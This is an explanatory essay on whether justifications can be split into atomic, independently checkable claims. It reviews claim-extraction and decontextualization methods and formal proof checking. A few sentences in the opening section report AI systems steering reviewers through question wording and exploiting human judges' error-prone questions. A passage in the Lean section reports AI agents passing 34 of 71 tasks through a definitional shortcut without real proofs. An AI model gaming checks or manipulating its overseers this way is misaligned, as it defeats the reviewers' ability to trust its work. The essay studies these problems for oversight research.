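# Whether real justifications can be split into independently checkable claims

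## Why split a justification into closed checks, and what splitting assumes

A justification is the reasons someone gives for a conclusion, together with the steps that lead from those reasons to it. Court judgments, medical diagnoses and accident reports all contain one. People usually check a justification by reading it from start to finish and deciding whether it holds up. They can also split it into small claims, put each claim to a judge (a person or an AI model) as a question with a fixed set of answers, and work out a verdict on the whole from the answers. Researchers have tried versions of this in automated fact-checking and in AI safety, where they hope it could let people check long arguments written by machines.

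One motive for splitting a justification is the cost of human review. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a language model that learns to write legal contracts. To grade a contract, someone would have to confirm that every passage is right, which is far too expensive to do for each training example. They therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, and look for procedures that consult it only a few times. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had pursued the same goal in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by having two AI systems argue against each other.

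The other reason to split a justification is to guard against manipulation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that optimizing a model for human approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If the model also writes the questions the reviewer answers, it can steer the answers through its wording.

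*Universality and security amplification*, an early response by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes breaking large queries into pieces until each is too simple to contain an attack. An attack here is any sequence of messages that makes the person answering stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Simple queries are also few enough to test. Christiano estimated that ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and that with some deliberate searching they could match a test of 100 million random queries. He felt fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ queries to contain no attack, but fairly unsafe relying on a set of 10³⁰.

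Templates restrict wording in a similar way. A template is a fixed question with slots, such as "Does [evidence] support [claim]?" A closed check is a question about one claim or step whose possible answers are fixed in advance, usually yes or no. One template in *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." The machine cannot soften that question or add a reassuring aside.

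It can still influence what goes into the slots. An eight-word slot filled from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10³² possible contents. Most are gibberish, but there are far too many for people to test one by one. The choice of questions matters too. Geoffrey Irving, also of the AI Security Institute, describes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* how trained debaters might drift towards strange questions that people rarely encounter and tend to get wrong. A judge who errs on one ordinary question in a thousand offers little protection if debaters keep raising that question.

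Splitting a justification is a case of factored cognition, which means doing a large thinking task through many small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research non-profit, introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each of whom also has 15 minutes and can delegate in turn. The question is what this tree of workers could and couldn't do. Christiano conceded that some abilities would be lost, and he was willing to accept that. For example, a person who has learned French from examples may be unable to explain how she translates, so if no translator sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. People may well judge some arguments the way they translate sentences, in which case splitting those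 arguments would make the verdict worse.

### A fire report, taken apart

Suppose an investigator sends an insurer this (invented) report on a burnt-out workshop:

> The electrical panel is the most deeply burnt spot. A neighbour first saw smoke there. Deep burning usually marks the origin of a fire. No other cause fits better. So the fire probably began in the panel, and the insurer should treat it as electrical.

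It is short and quite ordinary, yet its lines do different kinds of work.

| Line of the report | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| The panel is the most deeply burnt spot | Observation: a visitor to the site could answer yes or no |
| A neighbour first saw smoke there | Testimony: it rests on the neighbour's memory and viewpoint |
| Deep burning usually marks the origin | Warrant (what licenses the move from the evidence to the claim), and a probabilistic one, because of "usually" |
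| No other cause fits better | Holistic step: its correctness depends on the whole body of evidence |
| The fire probably began in the panel | Probabilistic and defeasible step |
| The insurer should treat it as electrical | Practical step: it turns a finding into an action |

A probabilistic step makes its conclusion likely to some degree, but not certain. A defeasible step is a reasonable inference that further true information can make unreasonable. Many steps are both, but "probabilistic" describes how strongly the current evidence supports the conclusion, while "defeasible" describes how new evidence could affect that support. If the insurer learned that a broken window beside the panel had let air feed the fire, the panel would still be the most deeply burnt spot, but the burning would be much weaker evidence of where the fire started.

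Checking this report by splitting takes five operations.

1. **Extract the claims.** The checker pulls out atomic claims, statements that each carry one piece of information and that a judge can call true or false. The last sentence of the report yields two.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** "A neighbour first saw smoke there" means nothing without the sentence before it, so the checker rewrites it as "A neighbour first saw smoke at the workshop's electrical panel." Researchers call this decontextualization.
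3. **Ask a closed question.** The checker puts the claims into a template, for example "Does [the panel is the most deeply burnt spot] support [the fire began in the panel]?"
4. **Judge in isolation.** The judge sees that question and perhaps some evidence, but not the rest of the report or the other judges' answers.
5. **Combine the answers.** A combination rule turns them into a verdict on the whole.

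Ought (2020) tried something close to this with human judges. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A different expert picked quotations to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step and gave a credence from 0% to 100%, either in the main claim, assuming all the subclaims were true, or in a subclaim, given the quotations. The method distinguished some true claims from false ones, but its success depended heavily on how Ought pooled the judges' answers.

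### Combining the answers

Four combination rules are common. Write *n* for the number of steps and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for the judges' credences in them.

- **All must pass:** the verdict is yes only if every answer is yes.
- **Fraction supported:** the score is the number of yes answers divided by *n*.
- **Weakest link:** the justification passes only if its least credible step does, that is, if the smallest of the *p*ᵢ reaches a threshold *t*.
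- **Product of probabilities:** the score is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Ought used the weakest-link rule. It gives the same verdict as "all must pass" once a threshold has turned credences into yes and no, but it also records how weak the weakest step was. The other rules can come apart sharply, as two made-up sets of credences show (with a threshold of 0.5):

| Rule | Six steps at 0.9 | Five steps at 0.99, one at 0.4 |
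|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Accept | Reject |
| Fraction supported | 100% | 83% |
| Weakest link | 0.9, accept | 0.4, reject |
| Product | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Six fairly safe steps get a perfect score under the fraction rule, but the product rule puts the chance that all six hold only slightly above one half. Multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each credence already takes the earlier steps as given. The fraction rule also gives a high score to an argument with a gap in it. If the line about other causes fails in the fire report, the argument still scores five out of six.

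Strict rules leave little room for spot checks. The protocols that Chen and colleagues build for human judgment need a robust computation, one whose output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The most query-efficient of these protocols then needs on the order of 1/ε oracle queries. An argument in which all *n* steps must pass is about as far from robust as possible. One changed answer turns an acceptance into a rejection, so ε has to be smaller than 1/*n*, which brings the number of queries back to about one per step. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. This should reduce random errors, but it helps less when errors concentrate on one step, because changing one majority answer is enough to change the verdict.

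### Formal proof, where splitting works

Formal mathematical proofs are one kind of justification that people already check piece by piece with great success. Mathematicians write a proof as code in a program called a proof assistant, which checks that each step follows the rules of logic. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel does the checking. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, Chow, Liao and Qin (2026) used Lean to check a proof of a 1982 theorem about the curvature of three-dimensional spaces. Their source code runs to 1,945,081 lines. They expect AI systems to produce formal proofs in volumes that nobody could review line by line, and they want assurance to rest on the kernel, on audits of what each proof depends on, and on human scrutiny of definitions and theorem statements.

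Four features make such a proof divisible.

- **Every step is explicit.** The kernel accepts nothing because it is obvious. If the author leaves a gap, it shows up as an extra axiom when the user asks Lean to list what the theorem rests on. Chow and colleagues report only Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Each step can be checked locally.** To check a step, the kernel needs the step and the statements it relies on. It does not need a view of the whole argument.
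- **Later information never cancels a step.** A theorem that follows from a set of axioms still follows after someone adds more axioms. Logicians call this property monotonicity.
- **A valid step is certain.** If the premises are true, so is the conclusion, and length therefore costs nothing. A thousand independent steps at 99.9% each would all hold with a probability of only 37%, whereas a thousand valid steps leave the conclusion as secure as the axioms.

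Given these features, "all must pass" is the right rule. None of them holds throughout the fire report. Some premises are missing, checking the line about other causes requires the whole file, a new fact could undo the inference to the panel, and the words "usually" and "probably" show that the steps are uncertain.

Even in Lean, someone has to judge what the theorem says. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) states, "The kernel only checks proofs, not statements." The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can easily write a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann Hypothesis when it states something else. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks and lists human error in the theorem statement among the risks that remain after the strictest one.

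These mistakes happen in practice. During work on *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for statistical learning theory, three wrong statements survived several rounds of self-review by an AI system until a human found them by constructing counterexamples. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks from a group of AI agents through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. A statement can also be true but uninformative because nothing could meet its conditions.

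For mathematics this remaining job is manageable, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. Splitting a prose justification adds to the job, because each extracted claim restates something in the original and somebody has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. This problem already arises in *FaithSieve* (2026), a method that uses Lean to evaluate proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. A translation can drop an assumption, reverse an implication or replace the claim with a different one that happens to be provable. *FaithSieve* therefore treats a formal result as strong evidence only when the system has picked out the right local step and translated it faithfully.

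### Coverage, isolation and combination

Splitting a justification raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether the pieces cover the argument, whether a judge can assess each piece alone, and whether the answers settle the conclusion. Even if judges support 95% of the extracted claims, those claims may not make up the whole argument, and the conclusion may not follow even if all of them are true.

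Coverage is how much of the original justification the extracted claims contain. A program that collects the statements in the fire report gets six claims but misses the step from "began in the panel" to "electrical", which the investigator never wrote down. That step can fail, because somebody could have lit the fire in the panel. Unless the checker supplies the step, no judge will see a question about it. Extraction can also drop small words, and without "usually" the warrant becomes a much stronger claim that is false.

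A set of photographs may be enough for a judge to check the claim about the burnt panel in isolation. The claim that "no other cause fits better" is hard to isolate, because the judge needs a list of the other possible causes and the evidence for and against each, which is most of the investigator's file. The checker can hand over the file, but then the judge is redoing the investigator's job and the check is no longer small.

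Combining the separate claims into a conclusion can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues discuss overall safety assessments, which estimate how likely it is that an AI system is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that such an assessment could be catastrophically flawed even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong, because the pieces share assumptions and methods, and whoever combines them may misjudge how correlated their uncertainties are. The fire report could fail in the same way. Suppose the neighbour saw smoke near the back wall and identified the panel only after a firefighter had shown him the burn marks. Even if he is right, his testimony would add very little to the burn marks, and a rule that counts the two as separate support would make the case look stronger than it is.

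## Extracting atomic claims, and what is left out

Most current programs for splitting a text into claims build on a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023) to measure how accurate language models are when they write at length. A single verdict on a long answer is of little use to a developer, because most long answers are partly right and partly wrong. Even ChatGPT's individual sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

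FActScore starts by breaking a text into atomic facts, its term for atomic claims. A person or a model then checks each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and the fraction-supported rule gives the score:

*f*(*y*) = (atomic facts in text *y* that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over all the prompts it answers.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." It splits into four atomic claims, that Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so an encyclopedia supports two of the four claims and the sentence scores 50%.

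Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into facts, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers checked each fact against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in a biography from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Checking one biography of 26 to 41 facts cost about $4, so they also built automated versions of the check. For each system, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the human score.

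That accuracy partly reflects errors cancelling out. ChatGPT classified individual facts more accurately than the smaller model LLaMA, but it erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts. LLaMA combined with a second test made more errors, but they went in both directions, so the average was closer to the true value for two of the three systems. Cancelling errors are fine for ranking models, but they don't help someone checking an argument in which every step has to hold, because wrongly rejecting a good step doesn't make up for accepting a bad one.

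FActScore rests on three assumptions, restated in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts are equally important, and the source doesn't conflict or overlap with itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but of the 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective statements and three were labelling mistakes. They write that the method does not apply to facts that are nuanced, open-ended or debatable. Most justifications contain some of those, and their claims are rarely equally important.

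The biographies also contained facts that depended on earlier ones. If a text wrongly credits an actor with a film role, a later statement about how critics received the performance describes a performance that never happened. Annotators labelled such facts irrelevant, along with facts that were off topic. About 14% of InstructGPT's facts got this label, few of them for being off topic. Justifications normally contain this kind of dependence, because later steps are supposed to rest on earlier ones.

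### What counts as one claim

The Babbage sentence scores 50% only if the splitter produces those four facts. A coarser splitter might produce "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic," which each contain an error, so the score falls to zero. A splitter that misses everything except "Babbage was a mathematician" gives the sentence 100%.

Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models. They kept the texts and the checking method fixed and changed only the splitter. Four of their methods give an idea of the range:

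| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average FActScore | FActScore of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| A prompt that splits more coarsely | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| The method of Wanner and colleagues | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| A grammatical parser, with a language model to tidy its output | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |

Much of the spread comes from the parser, which produced nonsense such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." GPT-4 ranked below ChatGPT with the parser but first with every other method. Among the methods that prompt a language model, the average varied by only about two points and GPT-4's score by five.

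The number of claims varied much more, and some combination rules are very sensitive to it. Suppose a judge gives every claim a credence of 0.99 and the checker multiplies the credences as if the claims were independent. Twenty claims give a score of 0.82 and 44 give 0.64, so splitting the same text more finely could lower its score by more than a fifth.

So how small should the pieces be? One answer comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact is a property of an individual thing or a relation between individual things. Wanner and colleagues combine it with neo-Davidsonian semantics, an approach in linguistics that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson. It treats events as things too, so that the details of an action become properties of an event. Take the (invented) sentence "The electrician inspected the panel in March with a thermal camera." Its logical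 form is roughly

∃*e* [inspection(*e*) ∧ by(*e*, electrician) ∧ of(*e*, panel) ∧ in(*e*, March) ∧ with(*e*, thermal camera)]

In words, there was an event *e* that was an inspection, the electrician carried it out, it concerned the panel, it happened in March, and it involved a thermal camera. Each part is a property or a two-place relation and makes a natural unit for splitting. The shared variable *e* ties the parts to the same event, but that tie is lost when they are written as separate ordinary sentences. If the electrician inspected the panel by eye in March and with a thermal camera in July, then "The electrician inspected the panel in March" and "The electrician inspected the panel with a thermal camera" would both be true, but the original sentence, which says he used the camera in March, would be false.

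Wanner and colleagues split 21 example sentences by hand along these lines and gave them to a language model as a guide. The model then produced 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentence supported, against 31.7 with FActScore's prompt. They treat the higher count, along with their own reading of the claims, as a sign of quality. But a method can also raise the count by splitting sentences more than is useful. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators comparing extraction methods complained about claims such as "Longwood House is a place" and "3.2 is a number."

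Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but those could be split further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists." They also cite earlier findings that finer claims don't consistently improve fact-checking, and they drop atomicity from their criteria.

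People also disagree about how large an atomic claim should be. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote guidelines for extracting facts from German administrative documents and revised them several times. Two people then independently annotated three of the documents, and seven language models annotated 800. Agreement still varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. Annotators differed most in how they treated conjunctions and conditions, and the models sometimes left conditions out. Omitting a condition from a benefits rule changes the rule, and much the same is true of an argument.

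### Must atomic claims be independent?

The word "atomic" recalls logical atomism, the view that the world consists of simple facts, each of which a person can understand without the others. Russell was its main proponent, and his student Ludwig Wittgenstein defended a version in his early work. Wittgenstein required elementary propositions, the simplest statements there are, to be independent of one another, so that whether one is true never settles whether another is. Claims like these would be ideal for independent checking, since judges could assess them in any order without consulting each other, and no set of verdicts could be inconsistent.

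Colour statements don't fit this view. "This spot is red" and "this spot is green" seem about as simple as statements get, yet they can't both be true of the same spot at the same time. Wittgenstein at first assumed that a deeper analysis would break them into simpler statements that explained the conflict. In 1929, in his only published academic paper, he gave up that idea because everything that comes in degrees raises the same problem. Suppose someone analyses "the lamp has two units of brightness" as "the lamp has one unit of brightness, and the lamp has one unit of brightness." Repeating a statement adds nothing to it, so the analysis still describes only one unit. Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree can be elementary and still exclude one another.

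Real justifications contain many matters of degree, such as doses, dates, distances and depths of burning. "The panel is the most deeply burnt spot" and "the back wall is the most deeply burnt spot" can't both be true, but two judges who are each shown one claim and one photograph might well each accept the one they see.

Wanner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by dropping the requirement of independence and requiring only that each claim be made in the original sentence. This is sensible, but when claims overlap, the same mistake can be counted several times. FActScore's prompt often produces claims that repeat one another and add a detail each time, for example that someone earned a degree, that he earned it in mathematics, and that he earned it in mathematics in 1948. If he never earned the degree, all three are wrong. Schmidt and colleagues describe a trade-off between independence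 and brevity. Independent claims tend to be long because each has to include its own context, while short claims often hide a dependence on other claims. Adding that context is a separate task that can introduce errors of its own.

### What the extractors drop

Even a splitter that cuts in the right places may leave things out. To measure how much, Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research used 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from these answers and found a checkable factual claim in 63% of them.

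They then broke sentences into smaller elements and asked whether the extracted claims contained each one. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements. The numbers of stars and stripes are verifiable, and "iconic" is not. Claims that the flag is iconic and has "numerous stars and stripes" would miss both verifiable elements and include the one that a fact-checker should leave out. Metropolitansky and Larson compared three existing extractors with Claimify, a new one of their own:

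| Extractor | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |

DnD and SAFE extract nearly everything, checkable or not, while VeriScore is so selective that it misses over two fifths of the verifiable elements. Claimify best balances including verifiable content and excluding the rest, but it still misses about one verifiable element in eight. These figures may slightly overstate Claimify's performance, since the same people designed the method and the evaluation. They also used a language model to identify the elements, and kept only the 81% of sentences where its labels matched the human ones. However, when they checked 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the model's coverage decisions.

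The right-hand column measures a success for fact-checking, but in a justification, the unverifiable elements may include what the reader needs to assess. VeriScore's instructions tell the model to ignore advice and subjective opinions. Applied to the fire report, they would presumably remove the recommendation that the insurer treat the fire as electrical, which is what the insurer wanted the report for.

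Claimify also discards sentences that it cannot interpret with confidence. Depending on the language model it used, it labelled between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences "Cannot be disambiguated" and dropped them whole, including any clear parts. One type of ambiguity it looks for is especially common in arguments. If an investigator writes "The neighbour saw smoke near the panel, suggesting an electrical fault", the suggestion may be part of the neighbour's testimony or the investigator's own inference from it, and the two need different checks. Dropping the sentence is safer than guessing, but it removes both the testimony and the inference.

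How much remains after extraction depends heavily on the kind of text. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 respond to 200 prompts in each of several genres and counted the verifiable claims per sentence:

| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Stories | 0.03 |
| Replies to everyday ChatGPT requests | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
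| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

None of these genres consists mainly of argument. The closest collection in the study contains verdicts on moral conflicts from a Reddit forum. Song and colleagues used it to compare extractors but give no count for it. Even a high count wouldn't show that extraction preserves reasoning, because a history answer can include many dates but explain why something happened in only one or two sentences.

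VeriScore tries to penalise omissions by using an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support. Recall is min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *K* is the median number of claims that the tested models produce in that genre. Researchers still use VeriScore; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5. But its recall depends only on how many supported claims an answer has, not on which ones, so an answer can reach full recall with background facts and leave out its main reason. Min and colleagues give an example of this kind of omission in a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England, which covers how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she got it back and became queen.

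### Claims that lose their point when split

Some sentences are hard to split because what they claim is a connection between their parts. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disputes. A splitter can extract the undisputed fact that Congress impeached Johnson, but the claim that the impeachment set this precedent doesn't break down into smaller facts. VeriScore therefore aims to extract claims that each describe one event or state with all the necessary modifiers, even if this makes them longer.

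Longer claims are harder to check, however. When annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with Google search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted about 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague. For others, the search results didn't mention part of the claim or didn't confirm the connection between its parts. So a checker can keep the connection and struggle to find evidence for it, or cut it and verify the rest more easily.

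Two extraction systems from 2026 handle connections in opposite ways. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) describes a fairly small language model trained to split sentences into claims. Before writing any claims, the model has to list the relations they need to preserve, such as cause, comparison, negation and who said what. Training rewarded the model when a separate checking model reached the right verdict from its claims, and also when the claims did well on a quality checklist.

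The system's average macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported texts, was 71.75%, 6.2 points higher than with FActScore's prompt and 2.0 points higher than with VeriScore's. It used about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's prompt. The tests covered biographies, answers to questions about world knowledge, and Copilot answers. Magomere and colleagues show that a splitter can learn what suits a particular fact-checker, but their tests don't measure whether a reader could still follow an argument from the claims.

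Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, address sentences that still contain more than one claim after extraction. Their program analyses the grammar of each extracted claim and splits it further if it finds, for example, two full clauses joined by "and". This reduced the share of claims that fail their atomicity test by between 47% and 100%. Some of that reduction follows from the method, because the same grammatical test determines which claims are repaired and which count as failures.

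More importantly for justifications, the test also flags adverbial clauses, such as those that begin with "because", "if" or "unless". Splitting "The burning is deep because air fed the fire" at "because" would leave "The burning is deep" and "Air fed the fire", with no claim that one explains the other. Splitting an "if" sentence is worse, since it may produce two statements that the author never asserted. *CREDENCE* also checks that names, places, dates and numbers survive the split, but the warrant "Deep burning usually marks the origin of a fire" contains none of these, so it would get a perfect score even if the splitter dropped "usually". Tran and colleagues measure similarity of meaning separately, but the program doesn't use that measure to reject bad splits. They tested it on sentences from social media, Wikipedia and the news, where sentences that combine several facts are a more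 common problem than lost reasons.

The 2026 work closest to real justifications is in medicine. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues) splits the conclusions of Cochrane reviews into individual facts. These reviews gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and state what they jointly show. Two doctors rated 469 facts extracted from 200 sentences, some from the reviews and some from AI-written conclusions. They judged 96.4% of the facts faithful to the text and 96.0% complete, and judged 98.0% of the sentences fully covered by the facts.

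This is a strong result on difficult prose that often includes statements about how certain the evidence is. But the doctors rated coverage one sentence at a time, so the figure doesn't measure whether links between sentences survived. Jung and colleagues also split only the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are usually a paragraph long. They left out the reasons for those conclusions, which are in the rest of each review, where the reviewers explain how they assessed the studies and reconciled conflicting results.

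### Premises that nobody wrote down

All of these methods start from what the author wrote, but arguments often depend on premises the author left out, as in the fire report's step from the panel to an electrical fire. An extractor built for fact-checking is not supposed to supply the missing premise. Metropolitansky and Larson require that the source text entail every extracted claim, meaning the claim must be true if the text is. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting claims the original sentence doesn't support. These rules stop language models from inventing claims and attributing them to the author, but they also exclude the warrants the author took for granted.

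Someone who wants to check the whole argument has to write the missing premise, and there are several candidates:

- **"Every fire that begins in an electrical panel is electrical."** This makes the step certain, but it is false, because somebody can light a fire in a panel.
- **"Most fires that begin in an electrical panel are electrical."** This is more plausible, but it only makes the conclusion likely.
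- **"Nobody lit this fire, and nothing else from outside the panel started it."** This is specific to the case and needs evidence that the report doesn't give.
- **"If this fire began in the panel, it was electrical."** This stays closest to what the investigator wrote, but it merely restates the step, so the judge learns nothing about why it should hold.

The choice of premise can decide whether a checker accepts the report. A hostile checker would pick the first premise and reject the report, while a charitable one would pick the second and accept it with some doubt. They could still disagree about the report even if an honest judge correctly assessed the premise each had chosen. Since Schmidt and colleagues' annotators differed so much over facts stated on the page, people probably wouldn't agree more closely on unstated premises.

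Some fact-checking tools go a little beyond the text. Tran and colleagues mention earlier work that breaks political claims into questions about what they state and what they imply. Claimify puts information it infers from context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what it added. Marking supplied premises this way would at least show whose claim the judge is assessing. But Claimify's brackets fill in who or what a sentence is about, which is usually easier than working out why an author thought one thing supported another.

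The checker could also ask the investigator to write out the missing premises. This removes some of the guesswork, but someone still has to judge whether the premises jointly support the conclusion, no matter how many the investigator adds.

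## Making a claim checkable out of context

Once a checker has a list of claims, the next step is decontextualization, which means rewriting each claim so that it can be understood on its own. Splitting removes the words around a claim, and those words often determine its meaning. Putting them back makes the claim larger again, so a judge who rejects it may be rejecting only the words the checker added.

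### A pronoun and a missing condition

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025), in *DNDSCORE*, illustrate the conflict with a faulty biography of Quentin Tarantino. It contains the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." The sentence has the wrong decade, but Tarantino is a director and an influential one. Here are its atomic claims, with the versions that a rewriting program might produce:

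| Atomic claim | True? | Rewritten claim | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was a director | Yes | Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director | No |
| He worked in 1930s cinema | No | Quentin Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director | No |
| He was highly influential in the field of directing | Yes | Quentin Tarantino was highly influential in the field of directing in the 1930s | No |

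The verdicts on the atomic claims depend on the judge knowing who "he" is. The rewritten claims don't have that problem, but all three now include the wrong decade, so the share of true claims falls from two thirds to zero. Rewriting the whole sentence before splitting it adds that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, which the splitter then extracts as a separate claim. If this happens for every sentence in the biography, the same easy fact counts many times and inflates the score.

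Replacing "he" with "Quentin Tarantino" would have worked here, but a name is not always enough. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim comes from a text about a Swedish footballer. Unless the claim says she is the footballer, a document about a different Ann Jansson could seem to confirm it.

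A missing condition is harder to notice than an unresolved pronoun. Another of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, "All taxes must be paid by April 15", seems complete, and a judge can't tell from the wording that it applies only in the United States. They treat "In the US" as a necessary addition. Even then the claim is too broad, because April 15 is the usual deadline for federal income tax, and other American taxes are due on other dates. The checker could keep adding conditions, and each would make the claim more accurate but give the judge more to verify.

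The fire report's rule about deep burning also has the unstated condition that no draught fed the fire at one spot, which a checker can add only after thinking of it.

### Molecular facts

Gunjal and Durrett argue that atomic facts are often too small to check, and propose "molecular facts" that contain just enough context. A molecular fact has to meet two criteria:

- **Decontextuality.** Read alone, the rewritten claim *m* must mean what the original claim *c* meant in its context. They write that meaning as *I*(*c* | *x*, *r*), where *r* is the answer that contained the claim and *x* is the prompt that produced the answer.
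- **Minimality.** Among the rewrites that stand alone, the checker should choose the one with the largest |*E*(*m*)|, where *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support *m*.

Suppose the checker has to identify a man called Jason Martin. Describing him as a "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will confirm it. Choosing descriptions this way suits a fact-checker who can search an encyclopedia. It is less useful to an insurer with one file on a fire, where there may be only one relevant document whatever the wording.

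Their program produces molecular facts in two steps. First, GPT-4 identifies the claim's main subject and judges from its own knowledge whether others share the name. If so, it then picks a distinguishing detail, such as a profession or a birth year, and rewrites the claim to include it. The method handles only ambiguity in one name, so it would not check for a missing condition like the one in the tax example.

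Gunjal and Durrett tested how much harm unnecessary context does. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and rewrote the atomic facts in them with two existing kinds of prompt, a simple one and a more restrictive one from the fact-checking system SAFE. One rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that the *compilation* album "Blackpink in Your Area" came out in 2018. They then had a language model write an article that supported the other facts in the answer but left out the added one, in this case that the album is a compilation.

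An automatic checker now rejected 13.4% of the claims from the simple prompt and 3.9% of those from SAFE's prompt, even though the article supported the original facts. The researchers read these claims and found that many of the additions were necessary. After removing those cases, they estimated that the extra context was harmful in 9.6% of the simple prompt's claims and 1.7% of SAFE's. In a biography with 40 facts, the simple prompt would cause about four such errors.

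They also tested the opposite danger, too little context, on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on the right person's article. For the last two columns, they read 25 claims by hand:

| Version of the claim | Accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average words | Minimal | Still ambiguous |
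|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 | – | – |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 | 16% | 28% |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 | 24% | 76% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 | 52% | 24% |

All three kinds of rewriting improve accuracy, though molecular facts improve it slightly less than the simple rewrites do. The main argument for molecular facts is that they are minimal more often, a finding based on only 25 claims. Even with molecular facts, the checker got most of the unsupported claims wrong.

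### Showing the judge both versions

A checker can use both the small claim and the large one. Wanner and colleagues use a single prompt, DnD (for decomposition and decontextualization), to make a language model split a sentence into atomic claims and write a stand-alone version of each. In their scoring method, DnDScore, the judge then decides whether the atomic claim is true, given a reference article and the stand-alone version as context. In the Tarantino example, the judge can use the context to work out who "he" is and still answer only whether he was a director.

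On biographies by 12 language models, the average share of supported claims was 35.9% when the judge had only the atomic claims, 47.7% when it had only the stand-alone versions, and 51.6% when it had both. Adding the stand-alone versions to the atomic claims changed 17.0% of verdicts, with 16.5% of all claims going from false to true and 0.5% from true to false.

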